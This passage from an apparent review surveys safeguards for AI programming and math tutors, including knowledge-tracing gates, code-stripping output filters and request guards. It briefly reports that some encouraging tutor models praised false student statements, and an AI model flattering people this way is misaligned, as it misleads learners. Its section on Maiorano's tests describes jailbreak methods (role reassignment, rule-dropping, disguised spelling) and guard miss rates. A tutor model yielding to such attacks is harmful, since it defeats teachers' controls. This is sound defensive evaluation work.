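Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, describe a version that also includes a probability of forgetting.

*BEAGLE* (2026), a system that simulates students, uses typical values: an initial P(L) of 0.10, T = 0.25, S = 0.05 and G = 0.20. If a student with these values gets a percentage question right, the first formula gives 0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.345. Adding the chance of learning gives 0.345 + 0.655 × 0.25 = 0.509. If the student later makes a mistake, the estimate continues as follows.

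| Answer | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.509 |
| Correct | 0.873 |
| Correct | 0.978 |
| Wrong | 0.800 |
| Correct | 0.963 |

A gate either allows an answer or withholds it, so the designer has to choose a threshold for mastery. At 0.95, a common choice, this student's percentage skill would count as mastered after three correct answers, lose that status after the mistake, and regain it after the next correct answer. *BEAGLE* uses 0.7, which the student would reach after two correct answers.

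If this student had got the first question wrong, the estimate would still have risen, from 0.10 to 0.26, because the assumed chance of learning outweighs the evidence of the mistake. Pradhan and colleagues point out that different values of G, S and T can fit the same answers equally well. Two reasonable versions of the model may therefore differ on whether a student has mastered a skill.

Leaks create a worse problem because the formula counts copied answers as correct. If the tutor reveals that the answer is 90 and the student types 90, the estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.51. A few copied answers could open the gate and give the student full solutions. The obvious precaution is to leave answers that follow heavy help out of the estimate.

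### Is mastery a yes or no?

Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, tested the usual threshold on 543 students who used Rori, a math tutor on WhatsApp. They compared each student's final mastery estimate in one lesson with their results in the next lesson on that topic. Students who finished at 0.98 or above got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, compared with 69% for those between 0.95 and 0.98. About four percentage points of this gap remained after the researchers accounted for differences between students and problems. A gate set at 0.95 would treat both groups as having mastered the lesson.

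Most lessons ended with an estimate either below 0.3 or at least 0.98. This is not strong evidence for a simple yes or no, because Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that there are only two states and so tends to push its estimates towards 0 or 1 whatever the student's real knowledge is like.

Uncertainty also grows when a question needs several concepts. Most problems in the *SHAPE* benchmark use three directly. If the estimated probability that a student has mastered each concept is 0.95, and the three are independent, the probability that the student has mastered all of them is about 0.86.

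A tutor can also use the probabilities to choose how to teach, without using them to decide whether to give an answer. *CogGen* (Li, Pea and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor for programming videos that does this with Bayesian knowledge tracing. The tutor gives more support on skills where estimated mastery is low, and asks students to explain their thinking where it is higher. Experts ranked the full system's messages above those of versions with some parts removed, but the evaluation didn't measure whether students learned more.

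*SHAPE* also treats the student's state as fixed, a simplification that updating the estimates would address. In a real conversation, a student might learn percentages from the tutor's first few questions and no longer need the answer withheld.

### Where the map doesn't fit

Linear algebra suits a prerequisite map because later topics build on earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in fields such as philosophy, many ideas are related but have no fixed order. They also leave out misconceptions, partial mastery, and students who know an advanced concept but not its prerequisites.

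Even in math, an arrow can be too strict. A student might learn percentages through decimals instead of fractions. The map for the coat problem doesn't include that route, so the gate as defined would stay closed even though the student can solve the problem. Doignon and Falmagne's theory allows more than one route. In one of their examples, students can learn a type of problem after learning either of two different pairs of others, which simple arrows can't represent.

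It is also debatable whether mastery should entitle a student to the answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that questions about mastered material waste time, and that a student may have good reasons to skip a calculation or check a result. This is sensible for someone studying alone, but a teacher who assigns the coat problem as homework may still want every student to do it. A student who understands percentages and profit separately may also not see how to combine them. ALEKS partly avoids this second difficulty because its nodes are types of problem, so one that combines percentages and profit could have its own node.

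### Choosing what to teach next

A prerequisite map can also guide a whole course of study. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, built a tutor for people who ask to learn about a subject, such as tariffs or the Pythagorean theorem. A language model first draws a map of up to 20 topics, with the student's request as the goal. A small separate program, called a policy, then chooses the topic for each turn. The tutor model asks a question about that topic and judges the student's reply, and the policy uses that judgment to choose the next topic.

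The researchers trained the policy by trial and error on simulated students. To master each topic, a student needed a hidden number of interactions. The chance of a good reply was zero until the student had mastered the prerequisites, and then rose in equal steps. If the hidden number was four, the chance went from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%. The policy received a reward when the student mastered the goal and a small penalty for each turn.

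They then tested it on ten new subjects, including atomic structure and World War II, with a limit of 100 turns. The table shows how often the simulated student mastered the whole map.

| Who chose the topics | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy, with one of two small tutor models | 78% and 82% |
| Random choice | 28.3% |
| Gemini-Flash, which also held the conversation | 23.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, which also held the conversation | 3.3% |

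The two larger models had only 30 conversations each, so their scores are uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be chance. They seem to have struggled to work out what the student knew. When Tio and colleagues gave them the hidden numbers, both succeeded every time. Gemini-Flash also got worse as conversations grew longer, and increasingly jumped to the final goal or gave a choice the software couldn't read. The policy avoided this because it worked from a fixed set of counts for each topic instead of a growing transcript.

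However, the test favored the policy because it used only simulated students, who followed the same strict prerequisite rule as those the policy had trained on. Under that rule, a student who missed an earlier topic has no chance of answering a question about World War II, though a real student might still answer it.

Judging the students' replies is another weak point. The policy succeeded 93.3% of the time when it received each result directly, and relying on a language model to write and judge the replies lowered that rate by 11 to 15 percentage points. Tio and colleagues found that models trained to be encouraging sometimes praised false statements. If such a model also keeps the mastery record, it can count a student's mistake as evidence that the student is ready to move on.

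## CodeHelp: removing solution code from programming help

*SHAPE* uses a gate to determine whether a student may have the answer, but it does not check the reply that follows. *CodeHelp* (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, 2023) describes a web tool for programming students that checks the reply instead. The tool has no record of what a student knows and no reference solution. It instructs the model not to write code, then uses an output filter to remove any code the model writes anyway.

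Programming suits this kind of filter because the answer to an exercise is usually code, and chat models normally put code in a marked block that software can find without solving the exercise. The filter is also needed often. Liffiton and colleagues cite a study in which 99% of GPT-3.5's replies to beginners' help requests contained code.

### Three prompts

A student fills in a form with the programming language, the relevant code, any error message and a question. CodeHelp treats each request separately and allows no follow-up, because its designers expected replies to go wrong more often as a conversation got longer.

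CodeHelp's first prompt has the model check whether the request contains enough information. If something is missing, the student sees a request for clarification along with the main reply, which is labeled as an attempt. Showing both means a mistaken check can't leave the student stuck answering a series of questions.

The second prompt produces the main reply. It tells the model to explain the problem and the concepts behind it without writing example code or correcting the student's program. It also tells the model to reject off-topic requests, which is a simple form of the request filters in other tutors. The software generates two drafts, checks each for code blocks and for words the teacher has banned, and keeps the better one.

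The list of banned words is a small prior-knowledge module. For example, a teacher who wants students to practise loops can ban `sum()`, the built-in Python function that adds up a list in one step. A banned word can still reach the student if both drafts contain it.

If the chosen draft contains a code block, CodeHelp uses a third prompt to have a model rewrite the reply without it. Just deleting the block could leave a phrase such as "change the line as shown" with nothing to refer to. CodeHelp's cheaper model could not remove code reliably, so the more expensive one did this step and succeeded "in nearly all cases". The whole process cost about $0.002 per request.

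### A faulty loop

Suppose a student writes this Python program for the coat problem:

```python
prices = [200, 250]
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = price
print(total * 0.2)
```

It prints 50 instead of 90, because the loop replaces the total with each price instead of adding the price to it. A draft reply might say "Your loop overwrites the total. Try this instead:" and then give the corrected loop:

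```python
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

After CodeHelp removes the solution code, the reply might read: "Your loop overwrites the total each time, so only the last price remains. Add each price to the total instead."

The student can no longer paste in the correction, but the reply still identifies the mistake and states the fix. This is a reasonable hint if the exercise is meant to teach Python's notation, but it gives away the decisive step if the exercise is meant to teach students how to keep a running total. The filter treats both cases the same way because it has no information about which skill the exercise is meant to teach.

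The fix can even reach the student as code, because CodeHelp's instructions allow inline code, meaning short pieces of code within a sentence, and the filter checks only for separate blocks. "Write `total = total + price`" would therefore pass. In a similar real case, a student's function was supposed to remove a character from a word but used a command that doesn't work on text. CodeHelp named the right command, explained what to put in it, and ended with the inline example `word.replace(character, '')`, which was all the student needed to correct the faulty line. Liffiton and colleagues present this reply as effective help.

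Removal can also spoil legitimate help. A student who asks how to write a loop in Python might get this example in a draft:

```python
for day in ["Monday", "Tuesday"]:
    print(day)
```

The snippet doesn't solve the coat problem, but the filter removes it because it is a code block. The rewritten reply has to explain in words where the colon goes and which line to indent, which is much harder to follow than code. This over-blocking mostly affects beginners, who are still learning the notation.

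Mistakes are also harder to spot in a description than in code the student can run. Another of CodeHelp's published replies instructed a student to print a word backwards by counting down from its length and using each number as a position. Python numbers positions from 0, so the last letter of an 11-character text is at position 10, and a program that starts at 11 stops with an error. The student would have to write the program before discovering the mistake, and might then blame their own code.

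### The class of 52

Liffiton and colleagues tried CodeHelp for 12 weeks in an introductory computer and data science course that 52 students completed. The teacher encouraged students to ask CodeHelp before asking for help in class. All but three students used it at least once, and roughly half the class used it each week. About half sent 30 or more requests, and one student sent over 600.

In a survey of 45 students, 80% agreed that CodeHelp helped them complete their work, 63% agreed that it helped them learn the material, and 95% wanted it in future computer science courses. The most common complaint, from 14 students, was that it was difficult to use, often because they didn't know what to ask. Five said that it suggested methods the class had not covered. During the semester, the designers added a teacher's list of banned words, which largely solved this problem.

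The teacher, who was also one of the researchers, wrote that CodeHelp did not "give away the answer". But the study did not report a leak rate or an over-blocking rate. The teacher's judgment also depends heavily on what counts as an answer, as the reply about removing a character shows.

### CodeAid: pseudocode and highlighted lines

CodeAid (Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues, 2024) keeps more of the solution's structure than CodeHelp does. It lets the model write working code, hides that code, and shows the student something based on it, often pseudocode, which is an outline of a program in near-ordinary language. For the coat loop, the pseudocode might read "for each price, add it to the total". Students can move the mouse over a line to see an explanation.

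A feature called Help Fix Code uses the hidden solution differently. The model corrects the student's program, and ordinary software compares the two versions and marks the changed lines. The model then explains each change. The student sees their own program with the faulty lines highlighted, but not the corrected version. In an earlier version of the feature, suggestions were much more accurate when the model wrote the correct code first.

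Kazemitabaar and colleagues offered CodeAid to about 700 students in a 12-week C programming course, and 372 used it. The researchers then assessed a sample of 1,749 replies. The table shows their judgments along with students' ratings from all uses of each feature.

| Feature | Correct | Correct and helpful | Students' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain Code | 95% | 95% | 4.17 |
| General Question | 91% | 84% | 4.04 |
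| Help Write Code | 92% | 82% | 3.29 |
| Question from Code | 66% | 55% | 3.28 |
| Help Fix Code | 63% | 42% | 2.67 |

Students gave their lowest ratings to Help Fix Code, which always withheld the corrected program. It was also wrong most often, so the low ratings don't show that students disliked the withholding itself. The models dated from 2021 and 2023, and a current model would probably make far fewer mistakes. But students still couldn't run the hidden code to check it, whereas those using ChatGPT could test its answers immediately.

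Only 2% of the sampled replies contained a code solution of one to three lines, not counting pseudocode. In 53% of the sampled replies from Help Write Code, CodeAid gave the exact solution the student had asked for, but in pseudocode instead of C. Translating it into C may still be useful work for a beginner who is struggling with notation. One teacher the researchers interviewed worried that such solutions would give away too much in advanced courses, where the method is often the hard part.

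Halfway through the course, students also asked for more sample code. Kazemitabaar and colleagues recommend that future tools distinguish examples from solutions. To do that, the filter would need information about which exercise the student is doing.

### SPARC: a filter with a plan

SPARC, a secure programming tutor from Virginia Tech, does have information about the exercise. In *Persona Reinforcement for Secure Programming AI Tutors*, Manikandan (2025) calls SPARC's main component a "learning safeguard proxy". It sits between the student and the model and combines a prior-knowledge module with an output filter.

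For each exercise, the prior module sets out a goal, the topics the tutor may discuss, and what the tutor must not reveal. One exercise covers buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a reserved block of memory. Its goal is to check the size of the input. The tutor may discuss C functions and safe ways to handle text, but must not reveal the full fix or a working attack. The module also supplies sample hints and a short entry from a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

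The model then writes a hidden plan containing a hint ladder with three levels of detail, and a second call turns one of these hints into the one the student sees. If the student clicks "Need More Clarity", the next hint is one level more detailed. Two clicks in a row on "Satisfied" lower the level again.

Finally, the output filter checks that the hint has at most 120 words, at most five lines of code, and no banned phrases. If the hint fails, the model repairs it or the student gets a stored hint instead. These limits stop long solutions, but the corrected coat loop is only two lines long and would fit within the five-line limit. Hints can also reveal the fix in words here, as in the sample hint that tells students to replace the unsafe function `strcpy` with `strncpy`.

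Twenty people, mostly graduate and advanced undergraduate students, tested SPARC. Each did four exercises with it and two with an ordinary GPT-4o-mini tutor.

| | SPARC | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises completed | 95% | 80% |
| Average attempts | 1.65 | 4.50 |
| Average time in minutes | 4.41 | 3.77 |
| Acceptable hints, according to a judge model | 80% | 10.3% |
| Acceptable hints, according to a person | 68% | 7.6% |

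Withholding solutions did not stop participants from finishing, and 80% of them found SPARC more useful for learning than the ordinary tutor. The study had no separate test of what they learned.

According to the thesis's abstract, SPARC never gave a complete solution. That may be true, but the person who rated a sample of 22 replies judged about a third of them too revealing to be acceptable hints. The judge model's scores are hard to interpret because they are inconsistent. On its scale of 0 to 3, SPARC's replies had a mean of 2.55 and a standard deviation of 0.51, but the table implies that a fifth of them scored below 2, which would put the standard deviation above 0.7.

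### When students can turn the guard off

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, gave 885 students in a large introductory course a guarded tutor with a "See Solution" button. After starting a chat, a student could press the button to get a full answer, including code. The students had three short programming tasks, and their teachers told them they were free to use the button.

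Half of the students never pressed the button, 18% used it on one task, 18% on two, and 14% on all three. Those who used it on all three averaged 66 on the course's supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never used it. Students who were already struggling had more reason to press it, so the difference doesn't show that the button lowered their marks.

About half of the students used the button regardless of how close to the deadline they started, except for those who started on the first day, of whom 35% used it. Some students said they pressed it because they were short of time, and others because they were stuck, wanted to check their work, or were curious. One who admitted to laziness asked the teachers not to "give us the option to be lazy". Some who avoided the button felt that using it would be cheating, even though the teachers allowed it.

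The experiment probably exaggerates the demand for solutions. The guarded tutor did not receive the task text, so students had to describe the task themselves, while the solution button sent the text automatically. The tasks also counted for only about 0.1% of the course grade.

### What students ask for in deployed courses

Guarded tutors also get many requests for answers. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 500 conversations from university courses, 400 with tutors designed to guide students and 100 with an unrestricted assistant. GPT-5 classified the students' messages and agreed fairly well with human raters.

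| | Guided tutors | Unrestricted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly seeking answers | 66.5% | 92.0% |
| Mixed | 18.0% | 6.0% |
| Mainly exploring the subject | 15.5% | 2.0% |

The guided tutors' conversations look better, but the courses used the tools differently. The unrestricted assistant was part of weekly programming assignments, while the guided tutors were optional and in other subjects. One guided tutor gave students practice with old exam questions, so a student who used it as intended could still count as seeking answers.

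Kobler and colleagues also measured how often students resisted guidance. The score counts a demand for the answer as 1 and an attempt to get around the guidance as a half, then divides the total by the number of times the tutor offered guidance. The scores were almost the same, at 0.227 for the guided tutors and 0.223 for the unrestricted assistant. A score of 0.23 could mean that, out of 100 offers of guidance, students demanded the answer 23 times or tried to get around the guidance 46 times.

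Two of the guided tutors served the same biochemistry students one after the other. Resistance was 0.156 with the first and 0.326 with the second, which Kobler and colleagues describe as stricter. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of strictness. Kobler and colleagues point out that the second tutor also came later in the semester, when students were tired and under more pressure, and nearly 60% of its use fell in a single exam week. The second tutor may also not have been stricter, since it was instructed to explain the answer if hints failed, while the first tutor's instructions contained no such exception.

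### Does strict filtering drive students away?

Teachers often worry that a student who doesn't get an answer will open another chatbot. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a physics teacher describes a guarded tutor for a class of about 15. It worked very well for students willing to engage but was useless for those who wanted answers, because an unguarded model was "two browser tabs away".

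*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Students in an introductory Python course were randomly assigned to four tutors, all of which withheld complete solutions. Two tutors only asked questions, and two gave short explanations. One of each kind had access to the task and the student's code, while the other had access only to the chat. The analysis covers 132 students.

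Of the students whose tutor asked questions and could see their code, 23% also used another language model, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. The difference was only a few students and was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). These students also gave their tutor the lowest rating for helping them complete the tasks, 3.53 out of 5, compared with 4.12 to 4.27 in the other groups. The differences in ratings between the groups were statistically significant.

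Strictness alone doesn't explain this pattern, because the tutor that asked questions without seeing the code did not have the same problem. Most of the 20 students who went elsewhere said the guidance was inadequate, for example too general or too rigid. Four complained of going in circles. The study may underestimate how many students leave, since it excluded anyone who never used the assigned tutor. Because every tutor had a guard, the study also can't show how many students would have used another model even without one.

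Students used other AI tools much more in the CodeAid course, although the rules banned them. In an anonymous survey of 200 students, 38% had used both CodeAid and ChatGPT, 19% only ChatGPT, and 23% only CodeAid. Students preferred ChatGPT partly for its code examples and fuller answers, but also because it accepted longer messages and was easier to use. CodeAid required students to rate each reply before asking another question, which put some off.

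Poor help can drive students away too. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) reports that 13 cybersecurity students switched from their course tutor to other resources, including other language models. Many participants complained about generic advice on fixing their programs.

Strict filtering probably drives some students away, especially when it leaves them with vague replies or one question after another, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Several of the teachers Kazemitabaar and colleagues interviewed suggested revealing code after repeated failures, perhaps with a deduction of points or a follow-up exercise in explaining the code. Another firmly opposed revealing solutions. The button that Kapoor and colleagues tested had no such conditions, and half of the students used it. It did, however, let teachers see who was asking for solutions and when.

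## Guards that screen students' requests: missed requests, false alarms and delay

CodeHelp, CodeAid and SPARC put their main controls on the tutor's reply. A request guard checks the student's message and can stop it before the student gets an answer. It needs no reference solution or finished draft, so it is easy to add to an existing tutor. However, it can miss an attempt to get past the tutor's rules, or raise a false alarm and stop an honest question, which is a form of over-blocking.

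### The same 480 requests

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) tested several guards on 480 requests to a programming tutor, in English and Brazilian Portuguese. Of these, 111 were honest requests for explanations, hints or help with a bug. The other 369 were attempts to extract a full solution or the tutor's hidden instructions. The methods included telling the model to drop its rules, giving it a new role, and disguising the request with an unusual format or altered spelling.

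Maiorano built one of the guards. It has four layers, listed here in the order in which they run.

| Layer | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Text patterns | Before the model writes | Compares the request with 30 patterns typical of attempts |
| 3. Isolation | Before the model writes | Puts the student's code between markers, and stops requests that try to break out of them |
| 2. Format check | After the model writes | Rejects replies with missing or extra fields, or with web scripts |
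| 4. Session check | Across the session | Slows down or pauses students who trigger several blocks in a row or send messages very quickly |

The format check is technically an output filter, but it doesn't detect leaks. When the tutor creates an exercise, one of the required fields is the correct code. The session check stopped nothing in this test because each request was separate from the others.

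The test also included two general-purpose guards. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier trained on a large collection of known attacks. It scores each request, and the designer chooses the score at which to stop a request. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit with a self-check that prompts a language model to decide whether a request may go through, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*. Maiorano ran NeMo with GPT-4.1.

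| Guard | Attempts missed | Honest requests stopped | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 69.65% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Maiorano's layered guard | 46.34% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard | 38.48% | 3.60% | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.22% | 1,471 ms |

### A thousand honest questions

NeMo stopped 18 of the 111 honest requests, or 16.22%. At that rate, it would stop about 162 of 1,000 honest questions from a class of 50, or roughly three per student. The sample is small, so the plausible range is wide, from 90 to 234 stopped questions. The layered guard stopped no honest requests, but that result is also consistent with a true rate of up to 2.67%, or 27 questions in 1,000.

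If the class also makes 50 attempts to get past the rules, NeMo stops all 50 along with the 162 honest questions, so fewer than a quarter of its stops are correct. In Maiorano's test, 95% of its stops were correct because more than three quarters of the requests were such attempts.

MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools handle millions of messages from teachers and students each month, had many false alarms from the judge models that review its replies afterwards. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, found that only 24 of 4,002 flags on a set of synthetic test cases were correct. They rewrote the rules to cover only clear failures, chose a judge model for each rule, and for most rules ran the judge several times, counting a failure only if every run agreed. After that, 43 of 88 flags were correct. A live request guard could use the same method with little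 extra computation or delay, since the check ends as soon as one run passes the request. But a request that should be blocked would also get through if any one run passed it.

The false alarm rate also depends on settings. On a more permissive setting, NeMo missed only 9 of the 369 attempts and stopped no honest requests. With a higher threshold, Prompt Guard also stopped no honest requests and missed 40.7% of attempts, which is better than the layered guard, although Maiorano says otherwise when discussing the results. These settings looked best on the test requests themselves, so they might do worse on new ones. For example, Maiorano used separate requests to choose Prompt Guard's original threshold, aiming to keep false alarms at or below 1%, but it produced 3.6% in the test.

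After a false alarm, Maiorano's tutor says that the student seems to be asking for a complete solution and offers to work through the problem step by step. A student who had asked why a variable is undefined might find this confusing but could still continue.

### What happened to the requests that got through

When the guard misses a request, the tutor model can still prevent a leak by refusing it. Maiorano instructed GPT-4.1 to act as a tutor and sent it the 171 attempts that the layered guard had missed. The model provider's content filter rejected 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100, so the measured leak rate was zero despite the guard's 46% miss rate.

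This result is good for the tutor as a whole, but it makes the guard's contribution hard to judge. Maiorano reports no similar run for the 198 attempts that the guard stopped, so the test doesn't show that the guard prevented any leaks. A pattern search graded the replies and could have missed a solution explained in words. NeMo ran through the same provider, whose content filter may account for part of NeMo's perfect score.

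A program generated all the requests from a bank of questions and imaginary students, and Maiorano reviewed them. The tutor had not yet launched, so there were no real messages to compare them with. Maiorano also adjusted the text patterns to let typical honest questions through, which probably helped the layered guard reach zero false alarms.

Text patterns depend heavily on wording. The layered guard missed 25.1% of attempts in English and 73.5% in Portuguese. It stopped every English request that gave the model a new role, but none of the Portuguese ones. A third of the Portuguese attempts matched no pattern. A student who rephrases a request after each block would test the same weakness, and a set of single messages can't measure how soon that student would succeed.

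### How much a delay matters

NeMo's delay averaged about 1.5 seconds, and one request in twenty took more than 4.7 seconds. The model calls cost $12.50 per 1,000 requests. Maiorano considers the delay too long for an interactive tutor, but there is reason to doubt this.

According to traditional software guidelines, a response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, one within a second keeps the user's train of thought, and attention drifts after about 10 seconds. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested longer waits with 240 people recruited online, who did writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o. The model started each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The length of the wait didn't noticeably change how people used the model, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated its replies as less thoughtful and less useful.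 Some took a pause as a sign that the model was thinking. The participants weren't students stuck on an exercise, and none of the replies were instant, but the experiment suggests that an extra 1.5 seconds of delay does less harm than blocking 162 honest questions.

Output filters usually make students wait longer. A chat program normally shows each word as the model writes it, but a filter that checks the whole reply has to hold everything back until the end. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a faster guard, gives the total delay as

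T = N/v + D

where N is the number of tokens in the reply, v is the number the model writes per second, and D is the time the check takes. For a reply of 160 tokens, a speed of 25 tokens per second and a check of 0.036 seconds, T is about 6.4 seconds. Almost all of that is writing time, during which the student could otherwise have been reading. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends this slower method where safety matters most, and makes it the default in its guardrail software.

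A request guard delays only the start of the reply. Software can hide that delay by running the check while the model writes, an option in NVIDIA's NeMo, but the model then sometimes starts a reply that the guard discards.

### CodeGuard: a classifier trained on course rules

General guards screen for attacks on a model's instructions, but a student can ask for a graded solution without doing so. In *CodeGuard*, Raihan, Erdachew and colleagues (2026) therefore built a guard around the rules of programming courses. Drawing on two experienced teachers and the academic integrity rules of 18 courses, they sorted requests into three classes: irrelevant, relevant and safe, and relevant but unsafe. Of the 20 kinds of unsafe request, four concern graded work, such as requests for complete solutions, and most of the others concern dangers such as malware and data theft.

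The dataset has 8,000 requests. The researchers took 3,000 irrelevant and 3,000 safe requests from existing collections, and had two language models without safety training write 100 of each unsafe kind. Only 400 requests, or 5% of the dataset, are about graded work. When people checked 1,000 requests by hand, they reclassified 23 of the 250 labeled unsafe as safe.

Raihan and colleagues then trained PromptShield, a small classifier with 125 million parameters, and compared it with other guards on the hand-checked requests. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its members that a classifier finds with the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

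| Classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| PromptShield | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 |
| Llama Guard | 0.60 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.57 |
| Random choice | 0.33 |

Training on course rules clearly helped on this test, but PromptShield had an advantage. It was trained on thousands of requests from the same sources as the test, while the language models were given a description of the classes and one example of each. Because two models wrote all the unsafe requests, PromptShield may also have learned to recognize their style. The score covers all three classes, so it doesn't measure how often the guard would block an honest question or miss a request for a graded solution.

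The labels are a harder problem because they can depend on whether the work is graded, which the text of a message often doesn't reveal. The safe class includes assignments written by university teachers, and one published example of a safe request asks for a complete Python function. The same request would be unsafe if the function were graded homework. Asking for help with a bug in graded code also counts as unsafe, although CodeHelp is meant to give that kind of help. CodeGuard's prepared refusal offers no hint, so a false alarm would leave a student without help. Raihan and colleagues have not yet tried CodeGuard in a class.

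Rules written for education also improve general guards. In *EduZone*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) had a language model pursue hidden aims, including academic misconduct, disguised as ordinary schoolwork. Without a guard, the tested models went along with misconduct in 53.8% of cases. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, left that rate unchanged with its usual rules but reduced it to 16.9% with a list of educational risks. With Llama Guard, the same list reduced the rate from 50.5% to 25.9%. These guards checked both requests and replies, so the results don't show which check accounted for the reduction. *EduZone* also doesn't report how many ordinary questions the stricter guards would have stopped.

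### Messages from real students

Rori, the math tutor on WhatsApp, has used a request guard with real students rather than in a synthetic test. In February 2024, its developers added a short chat that used GPT-3.5 to encourage students to see ability as something that grows with practice. Software checked both the students' messages and the model's, first against a list of curse words and then with a moderation model from OpenAI. If a student's message was mildly inappropriate, the software asked the student to rephrase it. If it found signs of self-harm or a serious threat, it ended the chat and alerted a person.

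By May, 8,168 students had used the chat. The guard flagged fewer than 8 in every 10,000 messages. The review team agreed that all the flagged messages needed a correction, though one had triggered the most serious response by mistake. The team also reviewed 48 conversations in which a message had a raised score but no flag. In 40 of them the student had written something that called for caution or correction, and GPT-3.5 responded well in 37. The reviewers found no objectionable messages from the model.

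Rori's guard looked for abusive, sexual or dangerous text, and a chat about attitudes to learning has no answer to protect, so the results don't show how well the guard would prevent answer leaks. They do show a use for request guards, which is to find students who need help from a person. An output filter can't easily do this because the signs appear in the student's message, not in the tutor's reply.

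False alarms were more common on 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise on simulated patients. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect unprofessional, unsafe or off-task messages collected during the platform's first evaluation. On 281 messages from new conversations, the best classifier caught 50 of the 61 unacceptable ones and wrongly flagged 17 of the 220 acceptable ones, or 7.7%. Like Rori's guard, it wasn't designed to detect requests for answers.

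### Why the reply still needs a check

Screening requests cannot replace checking replies, because an honest request can lead to a leak. Suppose a student working on the coat problem writes, "I got 450. What do I do next?" A guard should let this through, but the tutor would give away the next step and its result if it replied, "Take 20% of 450, which is 90." In the SocraticRepair comparison, GPT-4o leaked even though the simulated students had no setting for demanding the answer. A guard that caught every attempt to get past the rules would have prevented few, if any, of those leaks.

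Kobler and colleagues found that two thirds of conversations with guided tutors were mainly about getting answers. A guard strict enough to stop every request for an answer would therefore turn away a large share of the students the tutor is meant to help. The tutor could respond to many of those requests with a hint, but a guard that reads only the request can't check whether the hint gives too much away.

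## A data-structures tutor whose help limit is set outside the model

Pisan's tutor, described in August 2026, limits how much help a student gets, as *SHAPE* does, and checks the reply, as CodeHelp does. *SHAPE* doesn't check replies, and CodeHelp has no information about the student. In Pisan's tutor, ordinary code sets a limit on help, the tutor model writes a draft, and output filters compare the draft with the limit. The tutor serves two undergraduate courses on data structures, which are ways of organizing data in a program. The model imitates the style of the courses' teacher using material from several hundred lecture transcripts.

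### Eight rungs of help

The limit is a rung on a hint ladder. A short C++ function helps to show what each rung allows. The function should return true if a list of numbers contains any number twice, but it has a bug that Kapoor and colleagues used for one of the debugging tasks in their "See Solution" experiment:

```cpp
bool isRepeated(int a[], int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        for (int j = i; j < n; j++)
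            if (a[i] == a[j]) return true;
    return false;
}
```

The inner loop starts at `i`, so the function begins by comparing the first number with itself and returns true for any non-empty list. Starting the inner loop at `i + 1` fixes this.

| Rung | Help allowed | Example for this bug |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "You're close, and using two loops makes sense." |
| H1 | Restate or clarify the problem | "It should return true only if two different positions hold the same number." |
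| H2 | Point to a concept, slide or definition | "Look again at the slide on nested loops." |
| H3 | Ask a leading question about the next step | "What are i and j at the first comparison?" |
| H4 | Describe the approach in words | "Compare each number only with the ones after it." |
| H5 | Work through an example from a different problem | A loop that lists every match in a tournament |
| H6 | Give pseudocode with the key lines blank | An outline that omits where the inner loop starts |
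| H7 | Show the full solution | The corrected function |

Replies up to H4 may not contain code. H7 is available only when the teacher turns on a setting called explain mode.

### How the code sets the ceiling

Before each reply, a component called the policy core works out a ceiling, the highest rung that the reply may reach. It is ordinary code that makes no calls to a language model, and it never receives the text of the student's message. It applies these rules:

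- A student with a low mastery estimate gets a high ceiling, and a student with a high one gets a low ceiling. If a question involves several skills, the weakest one decides.
- If a student shows faulty code and asks for help with it, the ceiling is at least H4.
- During an exam on a skill, the ceiling for that skill drops to almost no help.
- Explain mode raises the ceiling to H7, except during an exam.
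- Restrictions for bad conduct come last, so no other rule can lift them.

Pisan's tutor gives the least help to students who have mastered the material, to make them work harder. The gate in *SHAPE* would give those students the full answer, and neither study compared the two rules.

A student cannot raise the help limit by pleading, claiming to have permission, or telling the model to play a different role, because none of this changes the stored record. A tutor that relies on its prompt lacks this protection, since the model that reads the student's message also determines how much to reveal.

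The student's words still reach the policy core indirectly. A small language model reads each message first and passes on a few labels, including which skills the message concerns and whether it contains an attempt at code. A student could therefore raise the ceiling by mentioning a weaker skill or pasting in faulty code. But mentioning another skill can't raise the ceiling above what the student's weakest skill already allows. Pasted code guarantees only H4, which still rules out code in the reply, and no combination of labels unlocks H7.

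The tutor model receives the help limit as instructions, which it may not follow. The filters are meant to catch replies that exceed the limit.

### One turn with the faulty loop

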